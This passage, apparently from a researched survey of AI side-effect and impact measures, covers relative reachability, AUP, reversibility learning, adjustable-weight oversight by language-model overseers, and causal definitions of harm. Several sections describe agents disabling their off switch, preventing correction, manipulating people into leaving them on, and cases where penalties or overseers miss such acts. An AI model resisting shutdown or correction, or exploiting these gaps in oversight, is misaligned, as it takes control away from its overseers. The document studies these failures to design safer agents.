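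This equivalence fails with the stepwise baseline because the agent's earlier actions determine b. The agent can raise the first term by taking the sushi off the belt before anyone eats it, which brings interference back. The 2018 penalty also applies at full weight on every step, so an agent that has done damage gains by finishing sooner. The future-task reward has only 1 − γ of its weight until the task ends, which removes that extra incentive to finish. The equivalence also fails in stochastic environments, because the expected minimum of two numbers is generally not the minimum of their expected values.

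The 2020 experiments added two harder worlds based on the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent collects two or three coins, with the same number of boxes in the way. Every solution is irreversible because coins vanish when the agent takes them, and the quick solutions also jam the boxes against walls. The table gives the average number of side effects per run.

| Extra reward | Vase on the path | One box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
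|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward worked only where the agent could complete its task reversibly. Once the first coin was gone, the agent could no longer earn that reward, whatever it did with the boxes. The exact future-task method avoided every side effect but ran out of memory with three boxes.

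The learned version estimates reachability instead of calculating it exactly. It combines the outputs of two small neural networks, one representing the current state and the other the goal. The networks learn from a store of 100 states that the agent has met, ten goals at a time. This version still removed about three quarters of the side effects with two boxes and two thirds with three, but the agent broke the vase in about one run in eight, which it never did with the simple reversibility reward. In the two-box world, the learned version had a tenth as many training runs as the exact version, which may explain part of the gap.

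The experimenters also set the weight more realistically than in 2018, using the largest weight that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or 90% of that reward for the learned version. This method doesn't require knowing which behaviour is safe, but it requires choosing a new weight for each task.

### Which options count

Relative reachability resembles empowerment, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its future. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and a later state, or roughly how many bits of the future its actions can determine. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, recall that in a deterministic world with discrete states, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. The agent has log₂ 4 = 2 bits with both vases whole, 1 bit with one broken and none with both broken.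 Each broken vase removes one bit, so a penalty on lost empowerment would be a hundred times as large for a hundred vases as for one, unlike the relative reachability penalty.

However, empowerment does not depend on which states the agent can reach. Suppose a visitor would have broken the right vase, but because of the agent the left one breaks instead. The agent can reach two states either way, so its empowerment is unchanged and it receives no penalty. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.25, because the agent can no longer reach the state where only the right vase is broken. Krakovna and colleagues make the same objection with an agent that destroys a vase while saving a dish of sushi. Rewarding high empowerment directly would also encourage interference, and they did not see how to define a version that avoids this.

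Counting options is useful only if the options stand for things people might want. Ji and colleagues proved that in worlds with finitely many states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to later tasks, provided the distribution of tasks favours no particular direction. If the distribution favours some directions, a highly empowered state may offer no such ability. In continuous worlds, the guarantee fails even when the distribution favours no direction.

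The future-task method also gives every possible goal equal weight, so being able to reach a room with both vases broken counts as much as being able to reach one with both whole. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, learned from human feedback. That seems necessary in any realistic world, but it makes the method depend on human preferences again.

These measures also count only the agent's options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about the future-task method. A robot that locks people out of a room receives no penalty as long as it can still get in and could later unlock the door. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* instead measures people's ability to reach their goals, but this requires the agent to model how people will behave.

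### The cost of comparing every pair of states

Exact relative reachability needs a value of R for every pair of states. Twenty vases give about a million states and a trillion pairs. Turner and colleagues note that the usual grid worlds have dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions. SafeLife is a set of test worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to their neighbours. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) concluded that relative reachability needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing worlds.

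Krakovna and colleagues proposed two shortcuts in 2018. The agent could average over a sample of representative states, as the learned version later did, or it could get partial credit for reaching states similar to the goal. If the distance between the state reached and the goal is δ, the credit is e^(−δ), which is 1 for an exact match and shrinks as the distance grows. Partial credit helps when the world is so detailed that the agent will never see exactly the same state twice, but someone has to decide what counts as similar.

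Newer methods learn a function that estimates the number of steps between any two states, which could replace the table of pairs. In a deterministic world, a distance of d steps gives a reachability of γ_r^d. The distance must be able to differ by direction, because a vase that breaks in one step can never be mended. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) points out that many learned distances are symmetric and therefore poorly suited to irreversible worlds. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses networks that always produce a quasimetric, which is a distance that may depend on direction but never makes a detour shorter than the direct route. These methods are meant to help agents reach goals, but a side-effect penalty needs the same distances.

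### Learning reversibility from the order of events

An approach that needs less computation is to learn which of two events usually comes first. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a dropped glass, which is always whole before it is in pieces. A rubber ball bounces back, so "ball in the air" comes after "ball on the floor" as often as before it. If an observer can reliably tell the order of two events, the change between them is probably irreversible.

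Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a neural network to estimate whether actions are reversible. They took pairs of observations that were close together in an agent's recorded runs, shuffled each pair, and had the network predict the original order. The recordings show the correct order, so nobody has to label anything as reversible.

Suppose an action leads from state s to state s′. Let φ̄ be the probability that s comes after s′ when both appear in a run, and let φ be the probability that the agent returns to s under its current policy. Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that

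φ̄ ≥ φ/2

The bouncing ball shows why the half appears, because it always returns (φ = 1) but comes second only half the time. A φ̄ near 0 therefore means the agent rarely returns.

That isn't the same as being unable to go back. If the agent takes every available action with probability at least p, an action that it could undo in K steps has φ̄ ≥ pᴷ/2. This bound is very weak when K is large. One Sokoban push in the paper takes 17 moves to undo, so with p = 0.1 the bound is 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, and a push could be reversible even if its estimate were practically zero. The network still judged Sokoban moves accurately, even though only about 1% of them are irreversible.

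Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimate both as a penalty and as a filter that redraws an action until one looks reversible enough. In a task where walking on grass spoils it, an agent with the filter learned to reach its goal without spoiling any, even during training, though it learned more slowly. With the filter, an agent that otherwise acted at random balanced a pole for the full 50,000 steps, while standard trained agents managed fewer than 3,000. The penalty suited Sokoban better. Ferret estimates that about half the levels need at least one irreversible push, and an agent with the penalty still solved nearly all of 1,000 levels.

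As a measure of side effects, this method has the same weakness as unreachability. It doesn't penalise breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, because the order of events is equally clear in both cases. It also has no baseline, so it counts a diner eating sushi as irreversible whatever the agent does.

Its estimates also depend on the agent's habits. If an agent always visits the kitchen before the garden, the network may classify returning to the kitchen as impossible. An earlier paper, *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019), used a learned quantity that rises when the agent does something hard to reverse. Grinsztajn and colleagues object that it relied on runs from a random policy, which may never reach the parts of the world that matter.

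*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) replaces the network with a count of how often the agent actually returned to a state within K steps. It combines this with a "rollback" that puts the agent back in its previous state after a bad move. In a small grid world beside a cliff, the combination reduced falls by more than 99.8%. However, in the paper's own tests, most of the improvement came from the rollback, which a robot that has dropped a vase cannot use.

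Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested current methods for learning reversibility. In their simulated worlds, a parameter sets how much of the environment is irreversible, for example by moving the target closer to a table edge. The simulator checks whether a state is recoverable by saving it and searching for a way back. They point out that the order of events can't identify a dead end once everything is still. An object lying out of reach on the floor looks the same played forwards or backwards, as does an object resting safely on the table.

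They also trained a network to estimate the chance of getting back to a starting state, using labels from the simulator and a recursion much like the one for R. When the estimate falls too low, a safety layer takes over from the agent. In a navigation task with a small trap, this cut the share of runs that ended in the trap from 63% to 0%. With a large trap, the share fell only from 89% to 88%, although a version with perfect knowledge from the simulator still avoided the trap every time.

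A task with a robot arm and a cube near a table edge had a different problem. With the dial at 0.8, the network's warnings were very accurate, but the cube still ended up on the floor in about 95% of runs. It was already sliding outwards at the start and the arm could not get in front of it, so even perfect knowledge did not help. Detectors that used camera images also failed to transfer between different kinds of handling task, which is a problem for a rule meant to cover them all.

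## Penalising changes in the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability treats every state as a possible goal, while attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses far fewer goals. The designer chooses a few auxiliary reward functions unrelated to the task, or generates them at random. AUP then penalises the agent for any action that changes how well it could do at them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the method in *Conservative Agency* and were surprised to find that even random goals made the agent careful.

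### The penalty and its scale

An agent's attainable utility for a goal is the best expected return it could get by pursuing that goal from now on. For each auxiliary reward function Rᵢ, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the attainable utility of taking action a in state s, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) that of taking the no-op. The penalty adds up the differences:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Comparing each action with a single no-op gives the stepwise inaction baseline described earlier. The size of a Q-value is arbitrary, because doubling a reward function doubles its Q-values without changing the best policy. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the penalty by the total attainable utility under the no-op:

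SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Suppose the robot stands in front of the vase and has three auxiliary goals, whose attainable utilities under the no-op are 9, 6 and 5. If it steps into the vase, they become 9, 1 and 8. The first goal is unrelated to the vase, the second requires the vase to be intact, and the third is easier with the vase out of the way. The penalty is 0 + 5 + 3 = 8 and the scale is 9 + 6 + 5 = 20. With λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, stepping into the vase reduces the robot's reward by 0.67 × 8/20 = 0.27. If a step around the vase changes the three values by only 0.2 in total, it reduces the reward by 0.007.

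Suppose, as in those experiments, that the robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the run. No auxiliary goal earns reward after the run ends, so the last step reduces every attainable utility to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, and the robot receives 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 for finishing. Ignoring discounting, the straight path yields a total of 0.33 − 0.27 = 0.06. The detour has three steps with small penalties before the last one and yields 0.31, so the robot goes around.

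The same calculation limits how large the weight λ can be. When λ is above 1, the penalty for the last step exceeds the reward for the task, and the agents in the 2019 experiments never finished. The limit depends on the reward, so a task with a reward of 50 would allow weights of up to 50.

The penalty also depends on the discount factor γ. If an auxiliary goal is to stand on a certain square, moving one step towards it or away from it changes the attainable utility by about 10% at γ = 0.9, but by only 0.4% at γ = 0.996. A low γ therefore penalises the agent heavily just for walking. With a γ very close to 1, however, the agent needs more training to learn the auxiliary Q-values.

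Relative reachability is a special case of AUP. It uses one auxiliary goal for each state, which rewards the agent for being in that state, and penalises only losses in the agent's ability to pursue these goals.

### Why random goals might protect the right one

Turner and his co-authors describe reward design as a repeated game. The designer states a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designer corrects the function after seeing a mistake. Most mistakes in this game do little harm. But an agent that has broken the factory's equipment will also do badly under the corrected reward. The agent should therefore preserve its attainable utility for the correct goal, even though nobody has written that goal down yet.

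Random goals can stand in for the correct one only if an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together, which they often do. Broken equipment hampers every goal that uses it, and spilt paint hampers every goal that needs a clean floor. In an AXRP interview, Turner said that an agent that dies can't achieve anything, while one that becomes faster gets better at most things. He also said that in 2019 he had no formal explanation of why the method worked.

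In a world where the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, Turner and colleagues needed only five random goals. This is indirect evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals are related. If they were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "have no side effects".

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) supplied part of the missing theory in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. They suppose that the true goal comes from a known probability distribution and that, at every step, the designer reveals it with probability p. Until then, they proved, the best policy is the one that maximises

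R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V\*_R(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The first term is the average reward under all the goals the designer might have, and the second is the average attainable utility for them. Relative to present reward, attainable utility has a weight of p/(1 − p), which is 0.11 if p is 0.1 and 1 if p is 0.5. The weight in this setting is not a matter of taste. It follows from how soon the designer expects to correct the agent. The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues is roughly the special case in which each possible goal is to be in one particular state.

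The theorem justifies keeping options open but doesn't quite justify AUP. It averages over goals the designer might really have, while the 2019 experiments used randomly generated goals. Its objective also rewards the agent for becoming better able to pursue these goals, whereas AUP penalises such gains. And the theorem assumes that the correction arrives at a time the agent can't influence. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent seeking to do well at many goals may prevent people from correcting it.

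The designer also has to decide what the random goals are about. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave the example of a world with an atmosphere. If the goals were drawn at random over the positions of single molecules, the agent would protect things nobody cares about, whereas people notice temperature and pressure. Turner replied that the auxiliary goals should have the same format as the task's own reward, which might refer to objects. The designer already faced this choice in the spinning fan example, and using random goals does not remove it.

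### Gains and the off switch

AUP penalises gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch, even though few owners would object to a more able robot. Suppose that people will shut the agent down unless it acts. Under the no-op, its attainable utilities fall to zero, so disabling the switch leaves all of them higher than the baseline. A penalty on losses alone would not apply here, but the absolute value in the AUP formula penalises the gain. It would equally penalise the agent for switching itself off when nobody had asked it to.

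Comparing an action with doing nothing for a single step can make the penalty for disabling an off-switch too small. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. At γ = 0.996, disabling it at once gives an attainable utility of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. The no-op still gives γ/(1 − γ) = 249, because the best policy for that goal would disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty is only 1. With inaction rollouts, the agent is on in one future and off in the other, and the penalty is close to 250. But to compute these rollouts, the agent needs a model that predicts the shutdown.

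In the interview, Turner said that AUP helps in the narrow sense of making agents accept being switched off. He did not think it would do much to stop an agent from manipulating people into leaving it on, and he would not call a capable AUP agent "corrigible", meaning open to correction.

Filan also asked why the penalty measures the robot's abilities when a broken vase is a loss to its owner. Turner answered that the robot's possible actions are known, while a person's are hard to list. He argued that as long as people can redirect the robot, what it can still do for them limits how much they can lose. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes a variant for groups of AI agents that would protect the supervisor's possible interventions instead of any agent's own options.

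### Five small worlds

The 2019 experiments used five grid worlds, each designed to test for one mistake. Depending on the world, the agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person pacing back and forth, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned 1 for completing the task. The experimenters also kept a score hidden from the agent, in which they deducted 2 for the mistake. In each trial they drew 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1.

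One version of AUP was model-free. It learned by trial and error over 6,000 runs and could compare only single steps. The full version used the same learned Q-values but planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, so it could use rollouts. The other versions in the table each change one design choice.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
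| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The model-free version left the off switch alone only when λ was above 1, a weight too high for it to finish any of the other tasks with a goal square.

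Relative reachability failed in the same two worlds as the versions of AUP that shared its design, one with the inaction baseline and one that counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalised gains. The experiment is therefore good evidence for those two choices, but weak evidence that penalising changes in the ability to pursue random goals works better than penalising changes in which states are reachable. AUP's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation.

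### A larger test in SafeLife

Each of these worlds contained only one thing the agent could damage. *SafeLife 1.0* provides randomly generated levels with many fragile patterns. A dead cell comes to life when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies when it has fewer than two live neighbours or more than three. The agent can create or destroy cells beside it. It also freezes the cells around it, so it can wreck a moving pattern by walking past. In some levels the agent earns reward for building patterns in marked areas, and in others for removing red cells. Green patterns stand in the way and do not affect the reward. Some levels also contain "spawners", which produce yellow cells at random.

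The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a run with what they would have been if the agent had never acted. It is an earth mover's distance, the least work needed to rearrange one pattern into the other. In the original benchmark, moving a cell by one square counts as tanh(1/5) = 0.20, moving it by ten counts as 0.96, and adding or removing one counts as 1. Two runs of a random world differ even if the agent does nothing, so the benchmark averages over 1,000 later states with the agent's actions and 1,000 without. An agent that disturbs nothing in a static level scores 0.

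Wainwright and Eckersley, who created the benchmark, tried a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. In static building levels, a weight of 1 cut the damage to green patterns from 35% to 21% of the maximum but also lowered task performance from 48% to 42%. In levels with spawners, the penalty had the usual fault of a starting-state baseline. When the task was to remove red cells, a weight of 0.5 raised the disturbance of the yellow patterns from 9% to 91%, because the agent destroyed new growth to restore the original scene. On a navigation task, a weight of only 0.1 cut the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

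AUP had to change to work here, because no agent could learn Q-values for a random reward on each of billions of states. In 2020, Turner and colleagues instead generated a single auxiliary reward from the agent's observations. Their agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw. They then trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from the code. They used a code of just one number as the auxiliary reward, without choosing what it would represent.

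The agent spent a million steps learning the Q-values for this goal. In the standard setup, it then spent another 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty, while the penalty's weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Starting with a large weight could have taught the agent to do nothing before it had learned the task. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and also shows results for the simple penalty on changed cells.

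| Task | Side effects left by AUP | Task reward with AUP | Penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Building, many green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Building, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward than AUP |

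In the three tasks without spawners, the simple penalty had a built-in advantage. Nothing moves there unless the agent disturbs it, so a charge for changed cells is nearly a charge for the hidden score itself. Its weakness is that it treats all changes alike. With AUP, reversible changes are cheap, and Turner and colleagues proved a bound on the cost. If the agent can surely get from one state to another and back, and the longer of the two journeys takes k steps, then no goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ in attainable utility by more than

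(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.97, the value they used, the limit is 2.9 for a change that takes three steps to make or undo. For an irreversible change, the difference can reach 33. An agent with AUP could therefore push crates and put them back later, which may be why it earned more reward than the agent with the simple penalty.

These figures come from agents tested on the levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time. A further experiment on the easiest building task used 8, 16, 32 or an unlimited supply of new levels. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, although even the worst version of AUP caused fewer than the unpenalised agent in every case. With unlimited levels and a code of 16 numbers instead of one, AUP could still reduce side effects substantially without losing reward. But the default version, which had left 28% of side effects in the main comparison,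 left just over half in this experiment. The exact percentages evidently depend a good deal on which levels the generator produces.

It is also unclear why the method worked. One auxiliary goal did well, but four or eight did worse, the opposite of what happened in the small worlds. Turner and his co-authors suggest that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable utility for most goals, so almost any single goal is enough to detect the damage. That doesn't explain why more goals would hurt. The choice of goal also mattered. A random weighting of the image's pixels removed 48% of side effects in the levels with spawners but few in the other tasks. The penalised agents also learned faster than the unpenalised ones in some tasks, so the experimenters wondered whether the penalty accidentally provided useful information about the task. If so, part of the improvement may have come from better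 training rather than from preserving options.

### Choosing the weight

The 2019 paper suggests starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that any error is on the side of caution. Scaling helps because the designer then knows that an agent will not finish a task worth 1 at any weight above 1. The 2020 version used in SafeLife left out the scaling, so it had no such threshold. The agent there was more cautious at a final weight of 0.5 than at 0.1, and it stopped moving at higher weights. Armstrong and Levinstein had thought lowering the weight in this way was too risky for a powerful AI. The experiments in small worlds can't settle whether they were right, because the agents couldn't do anything very dangerous.

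In the AXRP interview, Turner worried about the people who set the penalty's weight. If a low-impact AI is less useful, every company has a reason to turn its "impact knob" up a little further than its competitors, and it takes only one company to turn it too far. He still thought AUP could be useful for robots that should not break things, but had become less hopeful about it as a safeguard for very powerful systems.

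*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate utilities, for deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact (a version of AUP for agents that can't see the whole state) and the task. Their weights are so far apart that no amount of task reward can make up for a loss in a higher-ranked utility, so the trade-off doesn't need fine tuning. This resembles a hard limit, so whether the agent can do a task that needs some impact, like making the omelette, depends on what the low-impact utility counts.

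### Adjusting the weight during use

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati let the weight change while the agent is working. They also drop the Q-values. In their method, called Calibrated Collective Oversight, any function that gives an action a number can serve as an "overseer", such as a small language model asked to rate how honest the action is. The penalty keeps the form of AUP,

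Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a designated baseline action. The agent rates each available action with its own utility U and takes the one with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a).

Suppose a character in a text game can betray an ally or stay loyal, and staying loyal is the baseline. The agent rates betrayal 8 and loyalty 6. Five overseers rate loyalty 9, 9, 8, 8 and 9, and betrayal 7, 3, 6, 5 and 1. The differences add up to 21, so the penalty for betrayal is 21λ. The agent betrays its ally only if 8 − 21λ is greater than 6, which requires λ to be below about 0.095.

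This makes the method usable with language models, for which nobody can compute optimal Q-values. The AUP penalty is a prediction about effects, since a Q-value depends on what the action would lead to, but an overseer's score reflects effects only as far as the overseer foresees them. The absolute value also loses its original purpose. An action that all five overseers rate as more ethical than the baseline incurs a penalty just as a less ethical one does.

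After each step, the designer's chosen measure of harm gives a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the weight changes by

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ℓ(t) − α)

where α is the target rate of harm and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps therefore cancel one violation, which is why the long-run rate settles at no more than one in ten. In the example, two violations in a row starting from λ = 0 would be enough to rule out the betrayal.

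The proof is short. Adding up the changes over n steps gives

average loss = α + (λ(n) − λ(0)) / (ηn)

Let λ̄ be a weight so large that the agent takes the baseline action in every state. Once λ reaches λ̄, the loss is zero and λ can't rise further, so it never exceeds λ̄ + η. The average loss is then at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ(0))/η + 1) / n

The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one arranged by an adversary, but it can be loose at first. If λ̄ = 1, λ(0) = 0 and η = 0.1, the average loss may exceed the target by up to 0.11 after 100 steps and by up to 0.011 after 1,000. Overman and Bayati show that a fixed delay in observing losses adds only a term to the bound that shrinks in the same way.

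The argument depends on the baseline action causing no loss in any state. If doing nothing is dangerous, as for the driver on a winding road, each accident would raise λ and push the agent further towards letting go of the wheel. The overseers must also score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline. If they all miss a kind of harm, no value of λ will prevent it.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures that labels unethical acts such as deception, betrayal and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers, each responsible for one ethical concern. The games don't let the player do nothing, so the baseline was the option with the fewest violations. Only violations beyond that minimum counted as losses, so the baseline was safe by definition, even when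 every option was bad. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

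The violation rates came close to the targets, although the agent missed the strictest one in both games, probably because 100 steps were too few. In the first game, the agent could cut its violations by about 40% without losing reward. In the second, even the loosest target reduced its reward by about a fifth. However, separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations, so the rates depend on that model's judgement. The experiment also supplied a violation count for every option in advance, which an agent in an unfamiliar setting would not have. In a separate code-editing test, where λ could not fall below zero, the rate of harmful choices also stayed close to the target.

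A comparison with ordinary AUP, which has a fixed weight, used a grid world where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and the agent harms any it steps on. The two methods harmed animals on nearly the same share of steps, 22.5% with the fixed weight and 22.9% with an adjustable one, but the agent with the adjustable weight earned more reward (70 against 62). In a sample winter run, the fixed-weight agent once stood still for 33 steps, while the adjustable-weight agent explored almost twice as many squares. The adjustable weight reduced harm in the summer run from 88 to 61 but raised it in the winter run from 19 to 55, so the total rose slightly, from 107 to 116. The update rule could not prevent this because the loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, not how many.

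## Defining harm with a causal model

An impact measure scores how much an agent changes the world, whether or not the change leaves anyone worse off. A robot that smashes a vase its owner was about to throw away makes an irreversible change but does her no harm. A program that sells her shares the day before they double may make only a small, reversible change, but it costs her a lot of money. Since 2022, two groups of researchers have used causal models to define harm itself. Their definitions compare how well off a person is with how well off she could or would have been, so they need some account of what she values.

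### The comparative account and its trouble cases

The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall had the agent not done it.

The comparative account of harm has a problem with pre-emption, where one cause brings about a bad outcome before another can. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2024) repeats an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Autonomous weapons could raise the same problem. If a drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy, the account implies that the drone harmed nobody.

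The account also counts failing to benefit someone as harming them. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

### Harm as a shortfall from a default action

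Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a formula. Let a be the agent's action, x the circumstances it can't affect, y the outcome, and U the person's utility, a number for how well off she is. The designer also chooses a default action ā for comparison. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

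The sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default might have produced. The probability is counterfactual, so it takes into account what actually happened to this person. The maximum with 0 keeps only the cases in which she would have been better off under the default. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit b. The agent predicts the harm of an action by averaging h over the possible outcomes.

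The default action serves the same purpose as an inaction baseline, but it can be an action. If the default is that Batman keeps his golf clubs, keeping them harms nobody. If he were a shop assistant and Robin had already paid for the clubs, the natural default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm Robin.

The main example in the paper is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Richens and colleagues assume that three independent traits determine each patient's outcome: half would survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Patients die after treatment 1 only if they are resistant and would have died untreated, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Both treatments therefore have an 80% recovery rate.

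If survival is worth 1 and death is worth 0, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies but would have survived untreated. This is 0 for treatment 1. For treatment 2 it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because half of the allergic patients would have recovered on their own.

| Option | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
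| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The benefit minus the harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them, although Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. To capture that preference, they subtract a penalty for harm:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ · h(a, x, y)

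The weight λ is the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8, treatment 2 scores 0.7 and no treatment scores 0.5. The agent would choose treatment 2 over no treatment for any λ below 3. In general, the agent accepts extra harm only if it expects more than 1 + λ times as much extra benefit.

A second example shows how harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance, never makes the clever trade. It either enlarges the investment or cancels it, because its objective treats losses from market swings as if the assistant had caused them. A harm-averse assistant compares each option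 with leaving the investment alone, so the extra $10 counts as a benefit with no harm. It makes that trade only if λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, because the expected gain outweighs the harm penalty.

### Why outcome statistics are not enough

Richens and colleagues prove that choosing a better reward, such as one that penalises deaths after treatment 2 more than deaths after treatment 1, can't replace counterfactuals in every environment. They call an objective "factual" if it is the expected value of some function of the action, circumstances and outcome. They argue that ordinary rewards, risk penalties and learned models of human feedback are all factual. An action is strictly harmful if another action would give at least as much expected utility with less expected harm.

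A third treatment illustrates the idea of the proof. Treatment 3 also cures 80% of patients and kills the 20% who are allergic to it. This allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would survive untreated, so the treatment's expected harm is 0.1. In hospital A, everyone allergic to treatment 2 would have died untreated, so treatment 2 harms nobody. In hospital B, everyone allergic to treatment 2 would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2. The recovery rates are the same in both hospitals, so any factual objective ranks the two treatments the same way in both. An agent that prefers treatment 2 is needlessly harmful in hospital B, and one that prefers treatment 3 is needlessly harmful in hospital A. Retraining the agent after moving it to the other hospital doesn't help, because the outcome data are identical.

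The theorem extends this to any factual objective, as long as the person's utility depends enough on outcomes that no action's worst result is better than another's best. Every such objective favours a strictly harmful action under some change in the environment.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because it proves that a bad environment exists but doesn't show how often agents would meet one. The proof also restricts which actions the agent can choose between. An agent that always took the default would never be strictly harmful, because the default has zero harm by definition, but it would also never help anyone. More importantly, the harm-averse objective avoids the problem only because it includes the correct causal model of each environment. An agent that had only recovery rates could not tell which hospital it was in. The theorem therefore shows that avoiding needless harm requires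 knowledge that outcome data don't contain, but it doesn't show how an agent would get that knowledge.

Richens and colleagues also applied their objective to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model from a meta-analysis of randomised trials. The default was a dose of zero, and utility was the improvement in a patient's symptom score. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, their objective selected 17.3 mg. Accepting a 2% smaller effect reduced the expected harm by 90%, and accepting a 0.2% smaller effect halved it.

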